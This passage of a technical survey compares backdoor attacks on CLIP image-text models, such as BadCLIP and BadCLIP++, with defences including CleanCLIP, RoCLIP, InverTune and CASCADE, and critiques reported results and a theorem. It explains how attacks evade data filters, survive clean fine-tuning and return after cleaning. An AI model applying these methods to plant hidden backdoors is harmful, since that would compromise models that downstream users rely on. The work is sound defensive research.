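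A missing target should affect the two methods differently. InverTune needs the target to reconstruct the trigger, but the tuning afterwards compares only images. DECREE finds its pattern without a target, so TBAR needs one only for the captions in the forget set. With either method, the defender could search a much longer list, because each additional phrase requires one more text embedding. WaNet's narrow margin between "mushroom" and "agaric" suggests that a longer list would produce more near-ties. Ties between synonyms would do little harm, but a longer list would also give unrelated phrases more chances to rank first.

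## Comparisons with defences that do not unlearn

Every unlearning method must first locate the backdoor by identifying the poisoned pairs, the trigger or the target. If this step goes wrong, the unlearning can fail too, as it did when InverTune misidentified the target of a banana backdoor as "screen". The defences below skip this step. Most of them train a finished model further on clean data, aiming to weaken the backdoor. One, RoCLIP, changes the original training so that the backdoor doesn't form.

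### CleanCLIP

Training a poisoned model further on clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss can leave the backdoor almost intact. When Bansal and colleagues did this for ten passes over 100,000 pairs, the BadNets attack still succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images. The clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the link between the patch and the banana captions.

Their defence, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss that handles images and captions separately:

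$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde I_j$ is the embedding of a randomly distorted copy of image *j*, and $\tilde T_j$ is the embedding of its caption with some words replaced, swapped or deleted. The first sum pulls each image toward its own distorted copy and away from the copies of other images, and the second does the same for captions. The full loss is $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$, with both weights at 1 by default. The new term, which never compares an image with a caption, pushes the image encoder to represent what a picture shows. This should weaken a shortcut from the patch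 to the banana captions.

On models trained from scratch, CleanCLIP cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 10.5% for BadNets, from 99.5% to 9.8% for Blended and from 99.2% to 0.1% for WaNet, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. CleanCLIP's new loss alone cut every attack's success rate to below 1%, but clean accuracy dropped from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because nothing then kept images aligned with their captions.

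CleanCLIP also cut the label-consistent attack's success rate from 83.6% to 11.1%. This is the best argument for a defence that doesn't look for the backdoor, because a similarity filter like UBT's misses nearly all of that attack's poisoned pairs, and CleanCLIP doesn't need to find them.

CleanCLIP needs clean data. When Bansal and colleagues used the combined loss in the original training, on poisoned data, BadNets, Blended and WaNet still succeeded at least 88% of the time. Poisoned pairs left in the "clean" set could therefore preserve a backdoor. In most of these tests, the clean pairs come from CC3M, which lacks the experimenters' own trigger but still contains the birthday-cake backdoor.

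### Other kinds of clean fine-tuning

*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third, based on altered captions. In each pass, it picks 1,000 clean pairs at random and creates two new captions for each. One is a shortened true caption that keeps the subject, verb and object. The other is made false by replacing the adjectives, the verb or the nouns with random words. The third loss pulls the image toward the true version and away from the false ones.

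CleanCLIP's rewording hardly changes what a caption means, whereas these replacements train the model to distinguish captions that name different things. Xun and colleagues argue that this breaks the link between the trigger and the target text, even though no trigger appears in the data. The method adds little work. Against BadNets, 50 altered pairs per pass were enough to reduce attack success greatly after the first pass. Against the BadCLIP attack, they used 3,000 pairs instead of 1,000, but a defender who doesn't know which attack was used couldn't make that adjustment.

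*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) introduces PAR, which fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean image-text pairs. Its loss combines the CLIP loss with a term that pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the original poisoned model, up to a limit. The push is meant to remove the backdoor along with much else the model learned, and the CLIP loss then restores the useful part of what was lost.

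Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, keeps CLIP's weights fixed. It adds a small number of trainable vectors to the image encoder and trains them on a few labelled images from the user's task. One loss teaches the task, and another pushes the encoder's internal features away from their original values, so that features irrelevant to the task lose their influence. Sun and colleagues object that it needs precise tuning, and they left it out of their comparison of defences.

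### RoCLIP

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes RoCLIP, which protects the original training instead of unlearning a backdoor afterwards. RoCLIP keeps a pool of recent captions, about 2% as large as the dataset. In every third pass, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A clean street photo still gets a caption about streets. A patched street photo that came with a banana caption usually gets one too, because early in training its embedding is still far from those of the banana captions. RoCLIP uses the ordinary pairs in the other passes, and it distorts the images and rewords the captions in all passes.

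On a million image-text pairs from CC3M, 150 of them poisoned, RoCLIP cut the success rate of a patch attack from 78% to zero. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by nearly a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as on a par with ordinary CLIP's. Simple classifiers trained on RoCLIP's embeddings did better than those trained on ordinary CLIP's on nine of ten datasets.

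The caption pool may not be the main reason the defence works. In a smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs, the distortions alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, the pool alone cut it to 0.67%, and the two together cut it to zero. With 300 test images, 0.33% is one image. The attack was also weak, failing more than half the time without any defence, so it is hard to say how well either part would work against a strong one. The pool mattered more against attacks on a single chosen image, which still succeeded 12.5% of the time with the distortions alone.

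### Side by side

Sun and colleagues, who developed InverTune, made the widest comparison of unlearning with other defences on the same poisoned models. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Its second column of results is for clean fine-tuning with only the CLIP loss.

| Attack | No defence | CLIP loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
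| BadNets | 87.73 | 33.67 | 4.62 | 3.87 | 6.03 | 0.02 |
| Blended | 96.35 | 64.10 | 52.36 | 11.38 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| SIG | 82.57 | 55.59 | 36.72 | 9.89 | 22.94 | 0.28 |
| WaNet | 96.18 | 58.38 | 24.98 | 10.94 | 4.51 | 0.09 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 19.71 | 5.21 | 0.19 | 2.27 | 1.02 |
| BadCLIP | 98.36 | 86.03 | 75.17 | 21.16 | 17.78 | 0.49 |
| *Average CA* | *57.55* | *54.64* | *52.61* | *52.04* | *53.13* | *54.96* |

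InverTune defends best against five of the six attacks, tying with PAR on Blended, and keeps the most clean accuracy on average. CleanerCLIP does better against the sixth attack, BadEncoder.

The defences used different data, though. The four rivals used 500,000 captioned pairs from CC3M, while InverTune used 50,000 images from the training set of ImageNet, which is also the test benchmark. Training on labelled ImageNet images can be a strong defence by itself. When Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder of their from-scratch models as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 of them, no attack succeeded more than 0.17% of the time, and accuracy rose from 19% to about 41%. This turns CLIP into a classifier with a fixed list of classes, so it isn't a full substitute, but it would have been a useful baseline for InverTune, which starts from the same number of ImageNet images.

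CleanCLIP left more than half of the Blended attack intact in one paper, but the gap nearly disappears in others. With ViT-B/32 as the image encoder, Liu and colleagues found that CleanCLIP cut Blended's success rate to 2.24%, compared with 0.08% for UBT. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured 0.05% for CleanCLIP, slightly better than TBAR's result even with the real trigger.

### Why CleanCLIP's results vary so much

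The attack success rates below are percentages and are all for CleanCLIP against the Blended attack. The new source is *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attack of that name and also tested older attacks.

| Test | Image encoder | Before | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 99.67 | 0.05 |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 97.99 | 2.24 |
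| Bansal and colleagues, from scratch | ResNet-50 | 99.45 | 9.80 |
| Xun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 68.70 | 13.29 |
| The *BadCLIP* paper | ResNet-50 | 97.69 | 18.43 |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 96.35 | 52.36 |

The poisoning rate can't explain the spread, because all of these tests, apart from those on models trained from scratch, used 500,000 pairs with 0.3% poisoned. The rate does matter when it varies. With 1,500 BadNets pairs, Bansal and colleagues were left with an attack success rate of 7.7% when the training set had three million pairs and 24.7% when it had 500,000.

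The image encoder is a more plausible explanation, since the two lowest figures both come from ViT-B/32. But transformers aren't easier to clean in general. Against BadCLIP, Sun and colleagues found that CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 79.4% on ViT-B/32, compared with 75.2% on a ResNet-50 and 42.5% on the larger ResNet-101.

That leaves a range from 13% to 52% among the fine-tuned ResNet-50 models, which the amount of clean data doesn't explain either. The *BadCLIP* paper used 100,000 clean pairs, and Sun and colleagues used five times as many with a much worse result. For BadNets, more clean data seems to help. CleanCLIP left 17.1% with 100,000 pairs in the *BadCLIP* paper, but 1.9% and 4.6% in the two tests with 500,000. Bansal and colleagues, who varied the amount themselves, also found that BadNets fell from 53.0% with 10,000 pairs to 10.5% with 100,000, whereas Blended fell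 from 5.9% to 1.7% with 50,000 pairs, then rose to 7.2% with 100,000.

The hardest results to reconcile are Xun and colleagues' 13% and Sun and colleagues' 52%. Both cleaned a ResNet-50 with 500,000 pairs from CC3M, in batches of 64, for ten passes at the same peak learning rate. Their attacks differed more. Sun and colleagues trained the backdoor in for ten passes, and it succeeded on 96% of images before cleaning, compared with five passes and 69% for Xun and colleagues. A well-learned backdoor should be harder to remove, but the Blended backdoor in the *BadCLIP* paper was just as strong, and CleanCLIP cut its success rate to 18% with a fifth of the data.

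Sun and colleagues also used a different target, "mushroom" instead of the others' "banana". This probably isn't the reason, because in their own tests of BadCLIP with four different targets, CleanCLIP left attack success rates between 73% and 78%. The captions might explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attached 131 real captions about mushrooms to the poisoned images, while Xun and colleagues filled in a template. A trigger tied to many different wordings may be harder to remove, though nobody in these papers tested that. Some of the spread could also be chance, since Bansal and colleagues report both 9.8% and 7.2% for what appears to be the same Blended experiment.

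The source of the clean data also matters, and which source works better depends on the attack. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on two other caption datasets, COCO and SBU Captions. With COCO, BadNets still had a success rate of 29.3%, while Blended fell to zero. With SBU Captions, BadNets fell to 2.5%, while Blended still had a success rate of 19.7%.

In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), Verma and colleagues found that CleanCLIP's success depends on how the model was pre-trained. It works on models trained with the CLIP loss alone but fails, even after extensive tuning, on models whose pre-training already included a self-supervised loss. This can't explain the differences between the fine-tuned models in the table, which all started from OpenAI's CLIP, but it does mean that CleanCLIP's good results may not carry over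 to models trained in other ways.

### Repeated figures

CASCADE's evaluation may not provide an independent check. Chen and colleagues compare CASCADE with CleanCLIP, RoCLIP, CleanerCLIP and InverTune, and write that they reran every defence under the same settings, but some of their figures match those in earlier papers. They too give 18.43% for CleanCLIP on Blended. On six attacks, their clean accuracy and attack success rate for CleanCLIP are identical to those in the *BadCLIP* paper, although the two papers state different poisoning rates (0.5% and 0.3%). Their CleanerCLIP figures match those of Xun and colleagues on six attacks, and three of their attack success rates for RoCLIP match ones that Yang and colleagues measured on small models trained from scratch.

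Chen and colleagues give InverTune exactly the same success rates on BadNets, Blended, SIG and BadCLIP as Sun and colleagues had reported, even though Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the pairs with "mushroom" as the target and Chen and colleagues describe poisoning 0.5% with "banana". The clean accuracies differ by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Four matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be luck, though a single match between two numbers close to zero could be. These rows are therefore weak evidence that anyone has replicated InverTune, and the 18.43% is best counted as a single measurement.

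A neutral benchmark that ran each defence on the same poisoned models, with the same clean data and the same tuning effort, would settle much of this. The comparisons described here all come from teams with a defence or an attack of their own. The broadest is in *BadCLIP++*, which covers nineteen defences, five architectures and eleven datasets. Its purpose, however, is to show that a new attack survives the defences, and some of its figures for UBT repeat those in an earlier paper.

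### BadCLIP

BadCLIP is the attack that separates the defences most clearly. Its trigger moves images close to where CLIP already places real pictures of the target, so training on clean pairs hardly conflicts with it. These are the success rates after each kind of clean fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Test | CLIP loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *BadCLIP* paper, ResNet-50 | 92.50 | 89.60 | – | – |
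| Xun and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 96.22 | 69.87 | 17.85 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 86.03 | 75.17 | 21.16 | 17.78 |
| Sun and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 91.61 | 79.36 | 64.60 | 76.37 |

(Chen and colleagues also list 89.60% for CleanCLIP, which is one of the repeated figures.)

CleanCLIP fails far more consistently here than on Blended. It left about 70% or more in all of these tests, and 61% in a separate test by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. Using clean pairs from SBU Captions instead made almost no difference, with 87.2% left.

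CleanerCLIP and PAR look much better on a ResNet-50, where Sun and colleagues closely replicated the original CleanerCLIP result. Both mostly fail on ViT-B/32, possibly in part because of tuning. Sun and colleagues had to change PAR's learning rates because the original ones didn't reproduce its published performance on their larger clean dataset, and a schedule that suits one encoder may not suit another. PAR's results also varied with the target, from 11.7% for "ski" to 36.1% for "lemon".

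InverTune cut BadCLIP's attack success rate to less than 0.5% on both encoders, and UBT also removed this backdoor almost completely in the tests for *BadCLIP++*. The unlearning methods' lead against BadCLIP is therefore much larger than tuning could plausibly explain. It depends on locating the backdoor correctly, which for InverTune means identifying the target, as it did in these tests.

### The price of not looking

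Clean fine-tuning takes a lot of data. CleanCLIP used between 100,000 and 500,000 clean pairs in these tests, far more than InverTune or TBAR needed. Liu and colleagues also found that clean fine-tuning, despite involving no search, can be slower than UBT.

Papers disagree about RoCLIP's running time. Yang and colleagues measured an increase of about 6% over ordinary training, nearly all of it from the distortions. Chen and colleagues report that RoCLIP's search for similar captions lengthened training to almost 14 hours, while CASCADE added only 12 minutes to an ordinary run.

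The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the defender's training settings. Bansal and colleagues trained a poisoned copy of OpenAI's CLIP on 250,000 pairs at a low learning rate. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points, to 57%, but BadNets still worked on 17% of images. Xun and colleagues used the same method with twice the data and a learning rate 4.5 times as high. This reduced BadNets' success rate to 1.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this trade-off, because they can't test how often the backdoor still works.

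ImageNet accuracy may understate the damage these defences do. Over six other datasets, Chen and colleagues report an average zero-shot accuracy of 72.0% for the original CLIP, 60.1% for RoCLIP and 58.3% for CleanCLIP. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 51.4% with CleanCLIP.

Clean models lose accuracy too. In the *BadCLIP* paper, CleanCLIP lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned CLIP from 59.7% to 55.4%. Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone lowered it by the same amount, so the self-supervised loss isn't the cause. More likely, half a million or fewer web captions are a poor substitute for the 400 million pairs CLIP was trained on, and the model forgets some of what it learned from those pairs. InverTune does much less harm to a clean model, so someone who downloads a model that is probably clean would lose less accuracy by looking for the backdoor first.

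## Tests against attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence searches for backdoors can design the attack with that search in mind. Few results so far involve such an attacker, because most studies test a defence on attacks that existed before it.

### Strong attacks and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence it will face in mind. A strong attack isn't necessarily adaptive, and the same attack can be adaptive in one test and fixed in another. BadCLIP was at least loosely adaptive when tested against CleanCLIP, because it was designed to survive clean fine-tuning. It was fixed when tested against InverTune, which appeared later. InverTune's success against BadCLIP shows that the method can remove a difficult backdoor, but not what would happen if the attacker had read the InverTune paper first.

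An attacker who knows the defence may try to hide the poisoned pairs or the backdoored model from a detector, to make the backdoor survive removal, or to bring it back afterwards. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others, and changes that help an attack hide can also make it weaker.

### Why BadCLIP survives clean fine-tuning

The *BadCLIP* paper observes that defences designed for image-text models easily counter older attacks. It presents an attack meant to resist both detection and fine-tuning.

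The *BadCLIP* paper gives two reasons why the attack resists fine-tuning. First, poisoning changes the model's weights very little, because CLIP already tends to match images that carry the optimised trigger with captions about bananas. This leaves the defender little to undo. Second, the poisoned pairs resemble the clean data used for fine-tuning, since the trigger moves images close to real photos of bananas.

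A BadNets patch has neither property, and clean training does nothing to maintain its link to the banana captions. With BadCLIP, every real banana image in the defender's clean data helps keep the surrounding region of the embedding space tied to banana captions.

An experiment in *BadCLIP++* supports this account. The researchers froze the image encoders of backdoored CLIP models and trained a new linear classifier on their embeddings of ImageNet images. BadNets' success rate fell from 97.00% to 0.19%. BadCLIP still succeeded 76.00% of the time, while the other older attacks all fell to 1.4% or less. The classifier's training data contained no triggered images. Presumably, it learned which region of the embedding space contains real images of bananas, and BadCLIP's triggered images were in the same region.

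Neither property protects the backdoor from a defender who trains on triggered images. UBT, InverTune and TBAR all removed BadCLIP almost completely, though TBAR did so with the real trigger.

### What BadCLIP++ adds

BadCLIP++, published in February 2026, is the successor to BadCLIP and has the same lead author, Siyuan Liang. Liang also co-wrote both UBT papers, so the attackers knew how UBT works. They targeted signals that many defences share and ran the same attack against all the defences they tested, rather than tailoring a version to each.

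Data filters rely mainly on the mismatch between image and caption. BadCLIP++ weakens this signal by mixing the target into the original caption, so the caption still partly describes the image. The trigger looks like a small QR code, which is common in real photographs, and its position varies between images.

To help the backdoor persist, the attack makes triggered images cluster more tightly and closer to real pictures of the target. An attacker who also controls the training can keep the weights close to the original CLIP weights and in a region where the loss changes slowly, so small later updates have little effect on the backdoor.

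The experiments show how much each part contributes. These are attack success rates in per cent, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder:

| Version of the attack | No defence | Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |
| BadCLIP with mixed captions | 63.22 | 51.37 | 23.95 |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.92 | 93.41 | 81.13 |
| BadCLIP++, with control of training | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

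Mixed captions are harder to detect, but on their own they made BadCLIP much weaker, and CleanCLIP then removed most of what was left. The other changes to the poisoned data restored the attack's strength, but this data-only version still did slightly worse against CleanCLIP than BadCLIP had. The near-perfect survival rate applies only when the attacker trains the model and then releases it. An attacker who can only plant pairs in a dataset does less well, although 81.13% is still a serious failure for CleanCLIP.

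### Nineteen defences, eight success rates

The abstract of *BadCLIP++* gives an attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, with 0.3% of the pairs poisoned. The detailed results don't support that summary. Eleven of the nineteen defences only detect poisoned pairs, backdoored models or triggered images, and for these the paper gives no attack success rate. The results for the other eight, in per cent, are:

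| Defence | CA after, BadCLIP++ | ASR after, BadCLIP++ | ASR after, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss | 54.12 | 99.99 | 92.50 |
| TSC | 55.51 | 99.99 | 96.57 |
| CleanCLIP | 54.45 | 99.98 | 89.60 |
| ABL | 45.62 | 99.91 | 99.68 |
| UBT | 57.20 | 98.67 | 0.02 |
| RoCLIP | 57.03 | 97.05 | 90.13 |
| CleanerCLIP | 53.22 | 96.32 | 1.61 |
| SafeCLIP | 15.21 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

(TSC is a retraining method from 2025 that exploits symmetries in a network's weights.)

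Only four of the eight rates are above 99.90%, and SafeCLIP stopped the attack. The abstract also reports a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%, but that matches the drop from 59.69% to 58.92% before any defence was applied.

SafeCLIP succeeded, but it left the model nearly useless, with a clean accuracy of 15.21%. An unpoisoned model treated the same way reached only 20.94%, so most of the loss came from the method or from how the researchers ran it. SafeCLIP is meant for training from scratch, where clean accuracy on CC3M is about this low anyway. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much SafeCLIP would reduce accuracy in its intended use.

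The attack was also hard to detect. DECREE flagged 10% of the BadCLIP++ models, compared with 30% of the BadCLIP models and 80% of the BadNets models. SEER, which searches for an image trigger and a target text together, flagged 20% of the BadCLIP++ models and 10% of clean models. All the detection rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten models per attack, so small differences mean little.

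Among the data filters, DAO caught 68.38% of the poisoned pairs, so it missed about 470 if the data contained the usual 1,500. Another filter, VDC, uses a multimodal language model's answers to questions about whether the caption fits the picture. It caught 58.21% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 29.43% of the clean ones.

PSBD, which measures how much a prediction shifts under random disturbances to the network, flagged only 0.30% of the poisoned pairs but half of the clean ones. This is far worse than chance, so its score still separated the two groups, but in the wrong direction. A defender couldn't know the direction in advance, because the same rule flagged 94.20% of the poisoned pairs with BadNets.

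The results for filters that screen images at run time are harder to interpret. The paper measures detection by the area under the precision-recall curve and states that a lower value means better detection, the reverse of the usual reading. BadCLIP++ has the lowest value for all five filters. The researchers conclude that it was the hardest attack to detect, which fits the usual reading but contradicts their own definition, under which it was the easiest.

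### What the test says about unlearning

BadCLIP++ has faced UBT and a version of ABL, but the paper includes no test of TBAR or InverTune.

The ABL result probably isn't a test of unlearning. The appendix describes a method that flags the 1% of pairs with the lowest similarity and retrains the model on them together with the original data. It doesn't mention gradient ascent, although the paper's survey of earlier work correctly describes ABL as using it. If the researchers ran what the appendix describes, the model kept training on the poisoned pairs, so the backdoor would likely survive.

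The attacker's access in the UBT test is also unclear. The clean fine-tuning results come from the version in which the attacker controls the training, since the same figures appear in the experiments on each part of the attack. The paper doesn't state which version it used for UBT, ABL, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. This matters because RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are training methods, so a defender who trains a model with either one controls the training instead of the attacker.

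UBT probably failed at finding the poisoned pairs rather than at unlearning them. Its first step relies on the mismatch that mixed captions reduce, and a similar filter missed most of BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs in TraceGuard's tests. UBT also lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points after BadCLIP++, compared with 5.2 points after BadCLIP. This weakly suggests that UBT was unlearning something other than the backdoor in the BadCLIP++ case.

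### A theorem about clean fine-tuning

*BadCLIP++* also offers a theoretical argument that clean fine-tuning won't remove the backdoor. If triggered images lie close enough to real pictures of bananas, whatever improves the model on clean data should also help the backdoor, or at least not harm it.

Let $\bar v_{\text{ban}}$ be the average embedding of real banana pictures, $\bar v_{\text{oth}}$ that of other clean pictures, and $\bar v_{\text{trig}}$ that of triggered pictures. Write

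$$u=\bar v_{\text{ban}}-\bar v_{\text{oth}},\qquad \Delta=\bar v_{\text{trig}}-\bar v_{\text{ban}}$$

The length of $u$ measures how well the model separates bananas from everything else, and the length of $\Delta$ measures how far triggered images are from real bananas. The proof represents the effect of clean training on the embeddings by $u$ and the effect of backdoor training by $u+\Delta$. These point in broadly the same direction if $\Delta$ is shorter than $u$, because

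$$\langle u,\,u+\Delta\rangle=\|u\|^2+\langle u,\Delta\rangle\;\ge\;\|u\|\,\big(\|u\|-\|\Delta\|\big)$$

Training changes weights, though, and a change in the weights can move embeddings much more easily in some directions than in others. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the embeddings, and let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $JJ^\top$ to the smallest. The theorem then states that

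$$\|u\|>\kappa\,\|\Delta\|\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\langle g_{\text{clean}},\,g_{\text{bd}}\rangle\ge 0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient of the CLIP loss on clean pairs, and $g_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}$, the same loss on triggered images with banana captions. The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the backdoor works well.

A further bound describes what one step of clean fine-tuning, with step size $\eta$, does to the backdoor:

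$$\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}\;\le\;-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{clean}}\rangle+\tfrac12K\eta^2\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2$$

where $K$ limits the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the inner product is positive and the step is small enough, the right-hand side is negative, so clean training makes the backdoor slightly stronger. The model must also stay in the flat region of the loss where the attacker left it.

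### How much the theorem establishes

The conditions are hard to meet. The paper gives no value for $\kappa$, which could be large in a network with tens of millions of weights. CLIP's embeddings have length one, so $\|u\|$ can't exceed 2, and with $\kappa=100$ the average embedding of the triggered images would have to lie within 0.02 of the average embedding of the banana images.

The proof also assumes much of what it is meant to show. Most clean pairs have nothing to do with bananas, but the proof treats clean training as a push toward bananas and away from everything else. It also uses one matrix $J$ for clean and triggered images, which assumes that a given change in the weights moves both kinds in the same way. The disputed question is whether fine-tuning can change the model's response to the trigger without changing its response to real bananas.

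The researchers checked the theorem's conclusion by measuring the angle between the two gradients, using only training steps at which triggered images were close to the target. The average cosine was 0.035 (an angle of 88 degrees), and it was positive in 75% of batches. In the other quarter the conclusion was false, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. After clean fine-tuning, the cosine was positive in 92% of batches. For the original BadCLIP, the average cosine was about zero.

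These gradients are almost perpendicular, so clean training barely strengthens or weakens the backdoor. This is enough to explain, without the theorem, why clean fine-tuning fails. It also fits the suggestion by Pawelczyk and colleagues that clean training may never reverse what poison does to the weights.

At the largest curvature the researchers measured for BadCLIP++ (1.6 × 10⁵), and if the two gradients are equally long, the bound guarantees the backdoor's survival only for step sizes below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. That is roughly a tenth of the learning rate in their own fine-tuning tests, though the comparison is inexact because those tests used an optimiser that rescales each step. In practice the backdoor survived ten passes of fine-tuning, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

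### Why it doesn't cover unlearning

The theorem covers only updates computed from clean data. Gradient ascent on triggered images moves the weights by $+\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}$, and the same limit on curvature then leads to the opposite conclusion:

$$\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}\;\ge\;\eta\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|^2\left(1-\tfrac12K\eta\right)$$

The backdoor loss must rise for any step size below $2/K$, whatever the angle between the two gradients. BadCLIP++ seeks a flatter loss to protect the backdoor against clean fine-tuning, but a flatter loss makes $K$ smaller and so allows larger steps. The attacker's remaining advantage is that ascent begins slowly, because $g_{\text{bd}}$ is small when the backdoor works almost perfectly.

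If the theorem's conclusion does hold, a backdoor that clean training supports would be harder to remove without damaging clean performance. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises the backdoor loss also raises the clean loss, by about $\eta\,\langle g_{\text{clean}},g_{\text{bd}}\rangle$. With a cosine of 0.035, this first-order increase in clean loss should be small. Gradient alignment can't fully explain the collateral damage, though, because removing the original BadCLIP lowered clean accuracy more than removing other backdoors did, even though its measured cosine was about zero.

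TBAR or InverTune might still fail to remove BadCLIP++. The inequality describes a single step with the real trigger, and a defender who has to reconstruct the trigger could fail before unlearning begins. The simplest test of whether selection caused UBT's failure would be to run gradient ascent or TBAR with the real trigger.

### CASCADE against its own inventors

Chen and colleagues designed attacks specifically against CASCADE, their filter for poisoned pairs. The attacks weaken both signals the filter uses: the mismatch between image and caption, and the similarity among poisoned captions.

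All three attacks use a trigger optimised to make the image resemble the target's captions, which reduces the mismatch between image and caption. One keeps the usual template captions. Another paraphrases them, and the third replaces them with independently written descriptions of the target, so that the poisoned captions have less in common. The first row of the table gives averages over the nine fixed attacks. The false positive rate is again the one at which CASCADE catches every poisoned pair.

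| Attack | AUROC | False positive rate (%) | ASR without CASCADE (%) | ASR with CASCADE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 0.9867 | 5.79 | 80.37 | 0.12 |
| Optimised trigger only | 0.9577 | 8.76 | 90.26 | 8.49 |
| With paraphrased captions | 0.9475 | 10.99 | 82.43 | 9.60 |
| With new descriptions | 0.9385 | 11.38 | 78.69 | 11.03 |

The false positive rate rises by 2.97 to 5.59 points. The paper's text gives 3.69 to 6.31 points, which doesn't match its table. With the usual 500,000 pairs, the worst case would roughly double the number of clean pairs flagged, to about 56,600. A defender who discards them could tolerate that loss.

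The effect on the trained model is larger than expected from the detection scores. After filtering, the fixed attacks succeeded on about one triggered image in 800, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on one in nine. Some poisoned pairs may have passed the filter, or the optimised trigger, which is designed to make any picture resemble the target's captions, may also work on a CLIP model that has no backdoor. The attack success rate on an unpoisoned model would distinguish the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

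More varied captions made the attack harder to detect but also cut its success rate without a defence from 90.26% to 78.69%. Mixed captions also made BadCLIP harder to detect and weaker. Hiding the poison this way makes it harder for the model to learn the link to the target, so an attacker has to strengthen the attack some other way.

CASCADE has been tested against harder attacks than these adaptive ones. The original BadCLIP, a fixed attack, led to a false positive rate of 15.44%, and the label-consistent attack led to 11.51%. Because the adaptive attacks did less damage than existing ones, they don't establish the limits of the defence.

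One reason is that Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger against CLIP's own embeddings, while CASCADE also uses a separate captioning model to determine what the caption should be. They suggest that the first stage held up because a trigger that misleads CLIP doesn't fully mislead the captioning model. But the captioning model is public, and an attacker who knew the defence would know about it too. The attack also fixed the captions before optimising the trigger, rather than optimising the two together. The results therefore show that CASCADE withstands an attacker who knows its general principle, but not that it withstands one who takes every component into account.

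Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CASCADE can't counter attacks that change the poisoned examples during training. They didn't test it on BadCLIP++, whose mixed captions would challenge both stages of the defence.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the model may still contain most of what it learned from the poisoned data. Further training could then restore the backdoor quickly.

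Min, Qin and colleagues tested this on ordinary image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and cleaned the models with five defences. They then trained each cleaned model for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. These triggered images numbered less than 1% of those in the original poisoning, or fewer than 25 when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned.

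The backdoor returned after all five defences. The attack success rate rose back to about 82% on average after a defence that prunes suspicious neurons, and to about 85% after one based on fine-tuning. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same 1,000 images, so the cleaned models must have kept some trace of the backdoor.

The exception was a model that Min and colleagues had cleaned by fine-tuning it on images with the real trigger and their correct labels. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the average attack success rate was 1.34% after cleaning and 2.22% after the extra training. One of the five defences that failed did the same with reconstructed triggers, which can lower the attack success rate and still miss part of what the model learned.

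To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each cleaned model with those of its backdoored original. For most defences, the attack success rate had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model made up slightly more than half of the blend. For the model cleaned with the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The other defences seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the model is still close to its backdoored state.

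Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, computes each training step at a point partway back toward the backdoored model:

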